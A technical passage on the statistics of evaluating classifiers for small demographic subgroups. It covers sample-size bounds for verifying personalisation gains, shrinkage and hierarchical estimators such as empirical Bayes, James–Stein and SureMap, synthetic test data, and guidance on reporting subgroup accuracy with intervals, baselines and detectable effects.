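For 50,000 records, the same calculation allows three binary attributes, fewer than many medical algorithms use. The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues doesn't support their rule of thumb that each subgroup should have more cases than there are subgroups. Four attributes would divide 50,000 records into 16 subgroups of 3,125, which easily satisfies the rule, yet the bound on the sum is 53%.

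A similar limit applies to estimating γ. For 8 billion people and a typical error of 5 points, the paper gives the limit as 25 attributes, but its inequality allows only 24. Estimation looks easier than testing here mainly because the tolerance is five times as wide. With a typical error of one point, the same inequality allows 19 attributes.

### A tighter bound and a minimum group size

In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derive a stronger bound. The harmed subgroup in the older proof actually loses 2ε, which makes it easier to find than it needs to be. Setting the loss to ε replaces 4ε² with ε², so each subgroup needs about four times as many cases. For equal subgroups and ordinary classification error (0–1 loss, which counts each prediction as right or wrong), the bound is

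average error ≥ ½ × [1 − √((1 + ε²)ᵐ − 1) / (2√d)]

Solving for m gives the smallest subgroup size at which the bound permits an average error of v, with k binary attributes:

m = log(4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)² + 1) / log(1 + ε²)

For three attributes and v = 25%, the numerator is log(4 × 8 × 0.25 + 1) = log 9, or about 2.197 with natural logarithms. Dividing this by log(1.0001) gives about 22,000 cases per subgroup for a one-point gain, and dividing it by log(1.0025) gives about 880 for a five-point gain. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attributes.

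| Binary attributes | Subgroups | Cases per subgroup, 1-point gain | Total | Cases per subgroup, 5-point gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 22,000 | 440 | 880 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 176,000 | 880 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 35,000 | 1.1 million | 1,400 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 69,000 | 71 million | 2,800 | 2.8 million |

The requirement per subgroup grows slowly, but the total more than doubles with each attribute. All of these must be test cases.

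These sizes are necessary but not sufficient. With eight subgroups and a one-point gain, a test that compares the smallest measured gain with the best possible cut-off would need about 60,000 cases per subgroup in the worst case to bring its average error down to 25%. An error of 25% is also a lenient standard, and tolerating only 5% raises the minimum from 22,000 to 33,000.

If all 5,000 hospital records were test data, the formula would allow two binary attributes for a five-point gain and none for a one-point gain. With 32 equal subgroups of 156 patients, the gain would have to be at least 15 points in every subgroup. The real subgroups are far from equal, so the smallest would need an even larger gain.

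For 8 billion people, the newer bound lowers the limit by two attributes. With 17 attributes, no test can now verify a benefit to every group, again assuming equally sized subgroups, a one-point gain and an average error of 25%. For 50,000 records, the limit falls from three attributes to one.

Cornelis and colleagues also treat models that predict numbers, where the benefit to each person can take any value. If these benefits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the failure point for 8 billion people moves to 23 attributes. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, they give 26, but this figure relies on a rough approximation in the proof. An exact calculation with a scale of 0.1 gives 23.

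### Intensive care patients in MIMIC-III

MIMIC-III is a database of intensive care patients at a large hospital. Cornelis and colleagues trained neural networks on it to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, with and without age and race as inputs. They used only two values for each attribute and tested on 13,337 patients. The last column gives the gains as numbers of patients.

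| Subgroup | Test patients | Change in accuracy, points | Net change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 | +53 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.44 | +5 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | −8 |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.16 | −15 |
| All | 13,337 | +0.26 | +35 |

In the table, the attributes seem to help white patients at the expense of everyone else, though the apparent loss among younger non-white patients comes down to a net 15 people. Cornelis and colleagues report an error bound above 40% with ε set to 0.2 points, and putting the four group sizes into their formula gives 48.5%, so no test could reliably confirm that every subgroup gains 0.2 points. They suggest that a developer in this position would probably keep the generic classifier. That is sensible if collecting the attributes has drawbacks, but the bound is not evidence that the attributes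 did harm.

A larger ε makes the test easier, but less quickly than the formula suggests. For unequal subgroups, the formula averages (1 + ε²)ᵐ over the subgroups, and the largest subgroup dominates that average. The resulting bound falls below 25% once ε exceeds about 1.8 points. If the harmed subgroup is always the one with 696 patients, the same method gives a bound above 25% until ε reaches 3.2 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise note that equal subgroups are the best case.

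The results are even more discouraging for a heart disease dataset, whose test set had only 91 people, judging by the reported fractions. The largest apparent gain was 10 points for men aged 18 to 45, a difference of one man in ten. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that gains below 11.6 points can't be tested in this dataset. They seem to have used the older 4ε², and with ε² the minimum would be about 23 points.

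### How much depends on the worst case?

In the hard populations used in these proofs, exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Real models that differ only in a few inputs usually agree on most cases. This agreement reduces noise in the comparison, which is why McNemar's test ignores those cases. If the models differ in correctness on a share q of cases, repeating the derivation replaces ε² with ε²/q. At q = 10%, the minimum for three attributes drops from 22,000 to 2,200 cases per subgroup for a one-point gain, and from 880 to about 90 for a five-point gain.

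This is a large reduction for an ordinary audit, but it hardly changes the limit on attributes. Each extra attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so the maximum for 8 billion people rises only from 16 to 19. It also doesn't make the MIMIC-III comparison reliable, since the bound would still be 45% at a gain of 0.2 points.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative and that assumptions about the data could relax them. In their experiments on data derived from the Adult dataset, the error in estimating γ was smaller than the minimax lower bound, which is possible because the bound applies to the worst population, not all populations. The error was still close to the bound, so the worst case is not wholly unrealistic.

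Requiring a gain in every subgroup matters at least as much. To test a claim that personalisation raises average accuracy over the whole population by one point, d is 1 in the formula, and the minimum is about 6,900 cases in total, however many attributes the model uses. The same number of cases from one subgroup would be enough to test a claim about that subgroup alone, if the auditor chose the subgroup in advance.

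Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, test an average claim of this kind for treatments and training programmes rather than classifiers. Their test checks whether choosing an intervention for each person gives better average outcomes than giving everyone the single best one, so its results don't show whether every subgroup gains. They tried it on a job-training trial with 10,214 participants, after altering the wage data for those aged 18 and 19 so that the programme appeared to harm them. Assigning the programme by age bracket raised average wages by an estimated $10 a week, 3.6 standard errors above zero. In a depression trial with data on 647 patients, the test found no significant benefit.

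An auditor can compromise between checking only the average and guaranteeing a benefit to everyone by tolerating problems in a small share of subgroups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, which examines gaps between each subgroup's error rate and the average. Testing for the largest gap requires a sample that grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. They instead test the average gap among the worst-off subgroups, such as the worst quarter, which requires a sample that grows at most with the square root of that number. For 1,024 subgroups, the square root is 32, though the required sample also depends on constants and on the size of the gap.

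The test can use a smaller sample because it uses pairs of people from the same subgroup instead of estimating any one subgroup's error rate. If error rates vary between subgroups, two members of one subgroup are more likely to share an error than two people drawn at random. An auditor who can choose whom to sample can take two people from each of a random selection of subgroups. The required sample size then no longer depends on how many subgroups exist, provided that none has too much weight.

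Averaging over the worst subgroups can hide a serious problem in one of them. If one of 1,024 equally weighted subgroups has a gap of 30 points and the others have almost none, the average gap over the worst 256 is about 0.1 points.

Assuming that similar subgroups have similar gains could also make the stronger claim easier to test. In the worst case, one subgroup does worse while every similar subgroup is unaffected, so data from the others don't reveal the loss. If the gain for Hispanic women over 80 is likely to resemble the gain for other women over 80, data from those other women also help to estimate it. But six patients are too few to test whether the gains are similar.

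## How can a small group's estimate be improved with data from other groups?

The hospital data contain six Hispanic women over 80 and 614 other women over 80. If a classifier works about equally well for both groups, its results for the 614 also help estimate its accuracy for the six. Several statistical methods use data from other groups in this way to improve accuracy estimates for small subgroups. They leave the classifier unchanged, unlike the methods that share data between groups during training.

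There are two simple ways to estimate a small subgroup's accuracy. The subgroup's own measured accuracy is unbiased (right on average over many tests), but with few cases it is very noisy. The accuracy over all subgroups together varies little from test to test, but it is biased for any subgroup whose accuracy differs from the overall figure.

### A weighted average of the two

Suppose a classifier gets 12 of 16 cases right in one subgroup, or 75%, and is 90% accurate overall. A compromise gives the subgroup's own accuracy a weight of w and the overall accuracy a weight of 1 − w. The best w depends on two variances:

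- The subgroup's own accuracy has a sampling variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one case's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and n is the number of cases.
- True subgroup accuracies vary around the overall accuracy with a variance of τ², which is therefore the average squared error of using the overall accuracy.

If these two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the compromise is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

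w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

At 90% accuracy, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so σ²/n is 0.0056 for 16 cases. If the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025 and w is 0.31. The group's estimated accuracy is then 0.31 × 75% + 0.69 × 90%, or about 85%.

Moving a noisy estimate towards a better-supported value in this way is called shrinkage. The table shows how the weight and the typical (root mean squared) errors change with subgroup size.

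| Cases in the subgroup | Weight on its own accuracy | Error of own accuracy, points | Error of overall accuracy, points | Error of the compromise, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 12.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 31% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 74% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.93 |

With these variances, w equals n/(n + 36), so shrinkage has the same effect as adding 36 imaginary cases with an accuracy of 90%. Cross-Prior Smoothing also adds imaginary cases, but the user chooses how many. In shrinkage, the number is σ²/τ², so it is larger when the subgroups are more alike.

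A Bayesian analysis gives the same formula if both the true accuracies and the sampling errors follow normal distributions. It also gives a 95% credible interval, which is 77% to 94% for the subgroup of 16.

### Estimating the spread

Nobody knows τ in advance. The empirical Bayes method estimates it from the same test results and then uses the formula as if the estimate were exact. Measured accuracies vary both because the true accuracies differ and because of sampling error, so if all subgroups have n cases,

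τ² ≈ variance of the measured accuracies − σ²/n

Suppose 32 subgroups of 16 cases have measured accuracies with a standard deviation of 9 points. Their variance is 81 squared points, of which sampling error accounts for 56. The remaining 25 is the estimated variance of the true accuracies, so their standard deviation, τ, is 5 points. If the sampling variance is larger than the measured variance, the method sets τ to zero, and every subgroup's estimate becomes the overall accuracy.

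The estimated τ can be zero even when the subgroups really differ. With 32 subgroups of 16 cases each and a true τ of 5 points, this would happen about one time in ten. Having more subgroups, or more cases in each, makes the estimate more reliable.

Shrinking subgroups of different sizes also requires choosing the average to shrink them towards. Herlihy and colleagues derive a version in which each subgroup's weight in this average is proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/n). With a τ of 5 points, a subgroup of 1,000 cases would get about seven times the weight of a subgroup of six, although it is 167 times as large. The largest subgroups therefore affect this average much less than they affect the accuracy over all cases.

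### James–Stein

Shrinkage can help even without any assumption about how the true accuracies vary. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that normally distributed measurements are not the best estimates of their means when there are three or more means to estimate. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements do, whatever the true means are.

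A version for K subgroups keeps the following share of each subgroup's gap from the overall accuracy, or none of it if the result is negative:

1 − (K − 3)σ² / Σ nₐ(Zₐ − overall accuracy)²

Here Zₐ is the measured accuracy of subgroup a and nₐ is its number of cases. In the example with 32 subgroups, the share is 35%, compared with 31% for empirical Bayes. The estimate for the subgroup that scored 75% is again about 85%.

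The guarantee applies to the total error over all subgroups, so the error for one unusual subgroup can still increase. The formula also keeps the same share of the gap for every subgroup, even though a score from 600 cases is more reliable than one from six. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) found in *SureMap* that when data were very scarce, this kind of estimator often did worse than using the overall accuracy.

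### Structured regression

Neither method uses the attributes that define the subgroups. If a classifier does badly in every other subgroup of people over 80, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 should probably be lowered. Herlihy and colleagues account for such patterns with a regression that treats each subgroup as one observation and its measured accuracy as the outcome.

For the hospital data, each subgroup has 49 features. They include a yes/no feature for each of the 32 subgroups, and one for each of the four races, four age bands and two genders. The other seven describe the subgroup's patients, such as their average number of emergency visits in the previous year, the share with heart failure and the share readmitted. The regression predicts a subgroup's accuracy as a constant θ₀ plus a weighted sum of its features φₐ, with coefficients θ. It chooses θ₀ and θ to minimise

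Σₐ (nₐ/σ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of θ)

The first term measures how far the predictions are from the measured accuracies, giving more weight to larger subgroups. The second is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Without it, the 32 subgroup features would let the regression reproduce every measured accuracy, including the noise. With a very large λ, only the constant would remain and every subgroup would get the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by ten-fold cross-validation.

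The penalty favours coefficients that several subgroups share. If accuracy is 5 points lower in all eight Hispanic subgroups, a single coefficient of −0.05 for "Hispanic" can describe this. Eight separate subgroup coefficients would fit equally well, but their penalty would be eight times as large.

Small subgroups also need a larger gap to get their own coefficient. If σ² = 0.09, λ = 20 and everything else is held fixed, the lasso reduces a subgroup's own gap by 90/n points. A 15-point gap shrinks to zero in a subgroup of 6, to 9.4 points in a subgroup of 16 and to 14.1 points in a subgroup of 100.

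The weights require an estimate of σ². Calculating it separately for each subgroup would give an infinite weight to any subgroup with a perfect score, because its variance would seem to be zero. Herlihy and colleagues therefore average the variance estimates over all subgroups.

The lasso deliberately biases its estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals around them would be too narrow. To construct better ones, the researchers first use the lasso to select features, then fit a second regression that penalises only the features the lasso left out. They repeat both steps on many artificial datasets made by reshuffling the prediction errors.

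### Results on the hospital data

Herlihy and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict readmission and treated the other admissions as the whole population, so they knew each subgroup's true values. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions each and compared five ways of estimating six measures: accuracy, selection rate (the share of patients the model flags), false positive rate, false negative rate, precision and AUC.

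One of the five was model-based metrics, a Bayesian method that Andrew Miller and colleagues proposed in 2021. It models how a classifier's scores depend on a patient's features and true outcome, then calculates any measure from the modelled scores. It can't evaluate systems that don't produce such scores, like speech recognisers.

Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all gave much more accurate estimates than model-based metrics or values computed from each subgroup alone. The gains were largest in subgroups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to be best. Empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger subgroups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from shrinkage itself rather than the choice of method.

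The gain in certainty was smaller. Confidence intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as intended, but they were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. A standard interval 30 points wide would still be at least 24 points wide. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but these contained the true value much less often than they should have.

The researchers averaged coverage over all subgroups, so coverage could still be poor in an unusual subgroup even when the average is good. They also know of no standard way to construct confidence intervals for their James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimates, which is a practical reason to prefer the regression.

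### Testing why accuracy varies

A regression can also help explain differences between subgroups. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether adding features to a simple regression improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Herlihy and colleagues use a standard F-test without the lasso penalty. They leave out the 32 subgroup features because these would fit every measured accuracy perfectly.

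For the hospital data, they first added the seven "explanatory" features, which describe the patients, and then race, age and gender. The table shows the p-values.

| Measure | Explanatory features added to a constant | Race, age and gender added to those |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy | below 0.001 | 0.005 |
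| False negative rate | 0.093 | 0.735 |
| Precision | 0.316 | 0.470 |
| AUC | 0.281 | 0.726 |

The explanatory features do not fully account for the differences in the first three measures. The tests found no differences in the last three, but Herlihy and colleagues attribute the false negative rate result to small samples and do not treat it as evidence of equal performance. They add that an innocent explanation for a difference, such as poor microphones in speech recordings, would not reduce the harm, though it could help identify a remedy.

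The same approach can test for an interaction between two attributes, as it did for race and gender in the speech data. Without an interaction, a classifier that is 3 points less accurate for women and 5 points less accurate for Black people should be 8 points less accurate for Black women than for white men.

Herlihy and colleagues checked the tests on artificial versions of the hospital data in which they chose the cause of the differences. The interaction between age and race was significant when only middle-aged white patients differed from everyone else (p = 0.002), but not when age and race had separate effects that added up (p = 0.089). It was also highly significant when the outcome depended only on the average number of diagnoses, so a significant interaction is not conclusive.

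### SureMap

SureMap, the method of Khodak and colleagues, estimates from the data how similar subgroups are. For a split by sex and age, it assumes that a subgroup's true value is the sum of four random effects: one shared by everyone, one for the sex, one for the age band and one for their combination. Each effect has its own standard deviation, and these control how much each subgroup's estimate draws on data from the others.

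For example, if the standard deviations are 2 points for sex, 4 for age and 3 for the combination, a subgroup's variance apart from the shared effect is 4 + 16 + 9 = 29. Women over 80 and men over 80 have the age effect in common, so their correlation is 16/29, or 0.55. Women over 80 and younger women have only the sex effect in common, so their correlation is 4/29, or 0.14. Data from men over 80 would therefore affect the estimate for women over 80 more than the same amount of data from younger women.

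The model needs 2ᵏ standard deviations for k attributes, or eight for sex, age and race. Choosing them by cross-validation would mean splitting data that are already scarce. SureMap instead uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of a shrinkage method without knowing the true values. For equal-sized subgroups that all shrink towards one fixed value, the estimated squared error is

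(1 − w)² × variance of the measured accuracies + (2w − 1) × σ²/n

In the example with 32 subgroups of 16 cases, this formula gives 56 squared points if each subgroup keeps its own accuracy (w = 1) and 25 if all get the overall accuracy (w = 0). The minimum is 17, at w = 0.31, which is also the weight empirical Bayes gives. SureMap minimises a more general version of the formula over all its standard deviations.

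Khodak and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- a logistic regression that predicts from hospital records where diabetes patients go after discharge
- a language model, Llama 3, that predicts incomes in the Adult data
- a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper, tested on the Common Voice recordings

SureMap was significantly more accurate than every other method, including structured regression, on the first two tasks, with the largest gains in small subgroups. On the speech task, it was about as accurate as a James–Stein estimator, and the overall average was the most accurate estimate when data were extremely scarce. The researchers excluded subgroups with fewer than 40 records in the full data because their true values were too uncertain, so the experiments don't cover the rarest subgroups.

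Most of the improvement came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes. In a test on census data, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

### Borrowing from other organisations

When many organisations buy the same AI model, each can test it on its own users. SureMap can combine these results using only each organisation's subgroup averages and counts, plus an estimate of the variance. It shrinks each subgroup's estimate towards a value chosen using the other organisations' results. For example, a hospital with six Hispanic women over 80 would shrink its estimate for them partly towards the results for similar women at other hospitals.

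In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and treated each of 50 other states and territories as a separate organisation. With a tenth of the data, the method typically halved the error of the subgroups' own averages, and it improved the estimates in all but two places. In a speech experiment with 20 artificial organisations, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every organisation. Using data from even one other organisation gave better results than the best method that used no outside data.

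These organisations all tested the same model, so large differences between their results would have to come from their users or their data. Results for a different model, or one that a hospital has retrained, may be much less informative.

### Synthetic test data

Another way to share information between groups is to create artificial test cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes 3S Testing, which trains a generative model on the entire real test set, uses it to generate many new cases from a small subgroup, and measures the classifier's accuracy on those cases. A variant called 3S+ combines the artificial cases with the real ones.

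The artificial cases contain no new information about the subgroup, so the method can help only if the generative model learns relationships from everyone's data that also hold in the subgroup. For example, it might learn from thousands of patients how age and symptoms affect survival, and then produce realistic cases for an ethnic group with only 20 patients. If survival depends on something different in that group, the artificial cases will probably not reflect this. The method is therefore another form of shrinkage, but it makes it harder to see how much information comes from other groups.

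Van Breugel and colleagues estimated accuracy for subgroups defined by two attributes. The average error was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 points with real test data. They left out combinations with fewer than 100 cases, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates would be for the smallest subgroups. The 20.3-point error is also hard to explain, because with at least 100 cases, sampling error alone would produce an average error of at most 4 points.

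In the Adult data, their synthetic estimates were about 1 point off for two racial groups that each made up 1% of the data, or about 20 test cases. For a racial group that made up 9%, or about 190 cases, the synthetic estimates were off by 17.6 points, while an estimate from the real cases would typically be off by 3 points or less. Estimates from two other kinds of generative model were off by between 16 and 38 points in every racial group.

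The method estimates uncertainty by training several generative models from different random starting points and comparing their results. On average over five datasets, the resulting intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true value more often. But all the models are trained on the same test set, so their disagreement does not directly measure how much the results would change with a different sample of people. For subgroups with fewer than ten cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 percentage points wide. The Wilson interval for 9 correct out of 10 is 39 points wide, so most of the apparent precision must come from the models' assumptions about the subgroup. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data in this situation.

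### Hierarchical models for testing language models

Tests of language models have a similar structure, with questions grouped into topics and topics into broader domains. Running a difficult task can cost hundreds of dollars, so some tests have very few results per group. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing such tests, including ones with fewer than 20 results.

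HiBayES uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat each topic's success rate as a draw from a distribution for its domain. The models work with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that no estimate can fall outside 0% to 100%. They shrink each topic's estimate towards its domain's average (partial pooling). Unlike empirical Bayes, they also give the spread τ its own prior. The intervals then include the uncertainty about τ, and a chance estimate of τ = 0 can't make all the groups look identical.

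That prior must be chosen carefully when groups are small. In an example that compares coding and reasoning questions, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds. Near 90% accuracy, a spread of 0.1 is only 0.9 percentage points. If τ were fixed at 0.1, the subgroup that scored 75% on 16 cases would get an estimate of 89.8%. The example had 8,025 questions, enough to outweigh the prior and show a clear difference between 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, but a small subgroup has too few cases to do this.

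The framework also shows why the choice of distribution matters. GAIA is a set of 165 practical tasks for AI agents, and the institute ran each task about ten times per model. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so repeating a task added little information. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that did not.

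Luettgau and colleagues recommend concluding that two systems perform equally well if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is unsafe for small groups. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right in one group and 18 of 20 in another. The Wilson intervals are 88% to 92% and 70% to 97%, so the accuracies would count as equal under this rule, although the true accuracy in the second group could easily be 75%. Smaller groups have wider intervals, so they meet the rule's condition more easily. An equivalence test avoids this problem.

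In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used a hierarchical model to compare two classifiers on many datasets jointly. Its estimates were more accurate than those from averaging each dataset's cross-validation results separately.

Several later evaluations of language models also use partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to combine questions with different numbers of attempts, because its method stops repeating a question once the answers are consistent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between related topics but treats broader domains as independent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with a language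 model or with the internet. Cross-validation favoured models that pooled data across tasks over models that did not.

The narrower intervals that hierarchical models produce can understate uncertainty. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the hierarchical interval was narrower than a conventional one partly because the model assumed that the test items were exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. The approximation used to calculate the interval also understated the uncertainty. Exchangeability is a strong assumption for demographic subgroups, since an auditor often has a specific reason to suspect that a classifier works worse for some of them.

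Other researchers prefer to report nothing for very small samples. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. In the earlier example, a subgroup of 15 would get only 29% of its estimate from its own data, so a shrunken estimate for a smaller group would be based mostly on data from other groups.

### Can shrinkage hide a badly served group?

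Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method biases results towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose that, in the example with an overall accuracy of 90% and a τ of 5 points, one subgroup of 16 has a true accuracy of 70%. Its measured accuracy would average 70%, but its shrunken estimate would average 84%. An auditor who flags every estimate below 80% would flag this subgroup 75% of the time using its measured accuracy, but only 18% of the time using the shrunken estimate.

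The problem is worse when only one subgroup differs. If 31 subgroups have a true accuracy of 90% and one has 70%, the spread between subgroups is small, so empirical Bayes pulls each estimate strongly toward the overall mean. With 16 cases in each subgroup, the 20-point gap would be estimated at about 4 points.

Khodak and colleagues advise looking at confidence intervals as well as estimates. This helps only if the intervals don't rely on the same assumption as the estimates. For the subgroup with a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% credible interval from the empirical Bayes formula would contain the true value in only 7% of tests. The formula treats a subgroup four standard deviations below average as nearly impossible, so it attributes most of the low score to chance. The Wilson interval avoids this problem because it uses only the subgroup's own cases, but it is much wider.

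Unshrunken results, on the other hand, exaggerate disparity. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points and each subgroup has 16 cases, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points and the shrunken estimates 2.8. Neither matches the true spread, so an auditor who wants to know how unequal a classifier is should report the estimate of τ. For a subgroup whose true accuracy is 90%, the chance of a false alarm at the 80% cut-off is 7% without shrinkage and about 0.05% with it. Shrinkage also reduces the typical error for any subgroup of 16 unless its true accuracy is about 15 points or more below the overall figure.

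Part of the loss in detection comes from using the same cut-off for measured accuracies and shrunken estimates. If all subgroups have 16 cases and shrink towards the same value, their order does not change, and flagging shrunken estimates below 86.9% selects the same subgroups as flagging measured accuracies below 80%. The order can change when sizes differ. A subgroup that scored 50% on six cases would get an estimate of 84%, while one that scored 80% on 100 cases would get 83%. The second is the better candidate for the lowest accuracy if the assumptions hold, but an auditor who looked only at the shrunken estimates would not see that the classifier misclassified half of the first group.

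Structured regression and SureMap use the attributes that define each subgroup, which reduces the bias when a classifier works badly for everyone over 80 or for every Hispanic subgroup. This helps much less when the harm is specific to a combination of attributes, as it is for Black women and white men in the opening example. Race and sex have no separate effects there, so the gap could be detected only from the subgroups' own data.

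Shrinkage is therefore better suited to estimating many subgroup accuracies with a low average error than to finding the one subgroup that a classifier fails. The most useful step for finding that subgroup is to test more people from any subgroup whose own score is low. With 100 more cases from the subgroup whose true accuracy is 70%, the weight on the overall accuracy would fall from 69% to 24%, and the shrunken estimate would average 75% instead of 84%.

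## How should results for small subgroups be reported?

A published accuracy of 75% may mean that a classifier performs poorly on a subgroup, or only that it made three mistakes on 12 people. Readers need more than the percentage to judge which is more likely.

### One table, two versions

Suppose a team tests a readmission classifier on 32 subgroups (two sexes, four age bands and four ethnicities). Its overall accuracy is 90%, and the team publishes four of the results:

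| Subgroup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asian women under 40 | 100% |
| White women aged 60 to 79 | 92% |
| White men aged 60 to 79 | 90% |
| Black men aged 80 or over | 75% |

In this invented table, the classifier seems perfect for young Asian women and poor for the oldest Black men. A more informative version of the same results would look like this:

| Subgroup | Correct | 95% Wilson interval | Majority baseline | Readmissions found | Detectable accuracy | Why reported |
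|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women under 40 | 8 of 8 | 67.6% to 100% | 100% | 0 of 0 | 54% | Highest of 32 |
| White women aged 60 to 79 | 368 of 400 | 88.9% to 94.3% | 90% | 12 of 40 | 86% | Planned |
| White men aged 60 to 79 | 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 90% | 7 of 20 | 84% | Planned |
| Black men aged 80 or over | 9 of 12 | 46.8% to 91.1% | 75% | 1 of 3 | 59% | Lowest of 32 |

The detectable accuracy is the highest true accuracy at which an exact one-sided test at the 5% level has at least an 80% chance of showing that a subgroup's accuracy is below 90%.

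The perfect score comes from eight women, none of whom returned to hospital, so always predicting "no readmission" would also have scored 100%. The score of 75% is weak evidence that the classifier works poorly for the men in that subgroup. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% makes three or more errors in 12 cases 11% of the time, and the team picked this subgroup because its score was the lowest of the 32. But the data don't show that the classifier works well for these men, since the test would fail to detect a true accuracy of 70% about half the time. The clearest problem is in the largest subgroup, where the classifier missed 28 of 40 readmissions despite an accuracy of 92%.

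For each subgroup, a report should therefore give:

- the number of people, and the number of records if some people have several
- the number of cases in each class, and how many of them the classifier got right
- an interval and the method used to calculate it
- the majority baseline
- the smallest difference that the data could detect, and with what power
- whether the team also used any of these cases for training

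Readers also need to know how many subgroups the team examined, which ones it chose in advance, and whether it corrected for multiple testing. For a stratified classifier, they need the number of training cases in each subgroup too. A team with little space can publish each subgroup's confusion matrix, because the matrix's four counts are enough to calculate the accuracy, baseline and intervals.

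Choi and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of p-values, using at least two performance measures, and asking how large a bias is rather than whether it exists. They criticise an education study of 72 students, only 18 of them Hispanic, for calling a model "somewhat" better for Hispanic students than for white students based on AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80.

However, Choi and colleagues suggest that when an interval is wide and includes zero, researchers might cautiously interpret the model as fair. That repeats the mistake they warn about with p-values. An interval from −20 to +20 points is compatible with a large disadvantage, so the right description is "inconclusive".

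### A clinical model reported under TRIPOD

TRIPOD is a set of reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning as well as regression. Researchers who follow it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones, but they decide which subgroups are key.

Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, followed TRIPOD in reporting a model fitted to 6,940 patients. They chose their demographic subgroups in advance and limited them to Black, white, female and male patients to have enough people in each. They did not assess the 38 Asian patients separately, which is understandable because only about 11 of them would have had a cardiovascular event at the overall event rate.

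The researchers did not apply this limit consistently, though. They reported no separate results for the 295 Hispanic patients, even though Hispanic ethnicity was one of the model's eight inputs, but they did report results for the 261 patients who used both drugs. That group had 21% more events than the model predicted. Harris and colleagues point out that the intervals were very wide and did not rule out accurate predictions. This is a good way to report a small group, because readers learn about a possible problem and how uncertain it is.

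The researchers count it in favour of the model's fairness that the ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.00 in all four demographic subgroups, but this is almost no evidence, because they calculated the ratio on the patients they had used to fit the model. Fitting a logistic regression without a penalty makes the total predicted risk equal the number of observed events in any group that has its own yes/no input, and among everyone outside that group. The model had such inputs for being female and for being Black, so the ratio had to be 1 for women, men and Black patients. It also had to be close to 1 for white patients, who made up 86% of the patients who were not Black. To test the model's fairness, the ratio would have to be calculated on new patients.

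### The *meval* toolbox

Software can produce much of this information. The *meval* toolbox, designed mainly for medical imaging, creates an interactive report from a table of predictions, true outcomes and attributes. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and the maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar measures, and applies Holm's correction to the p-values.

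When there are too many subgroups to display, the toolbox ranks them separately by p-value and by the size of the gap, adds the two ranks, and shows the subgroups with the best totals. This favours gaps that are both large and well supported. Because the displayed subgroups are a selection, a report that reproduces the display should also give the total number tested.

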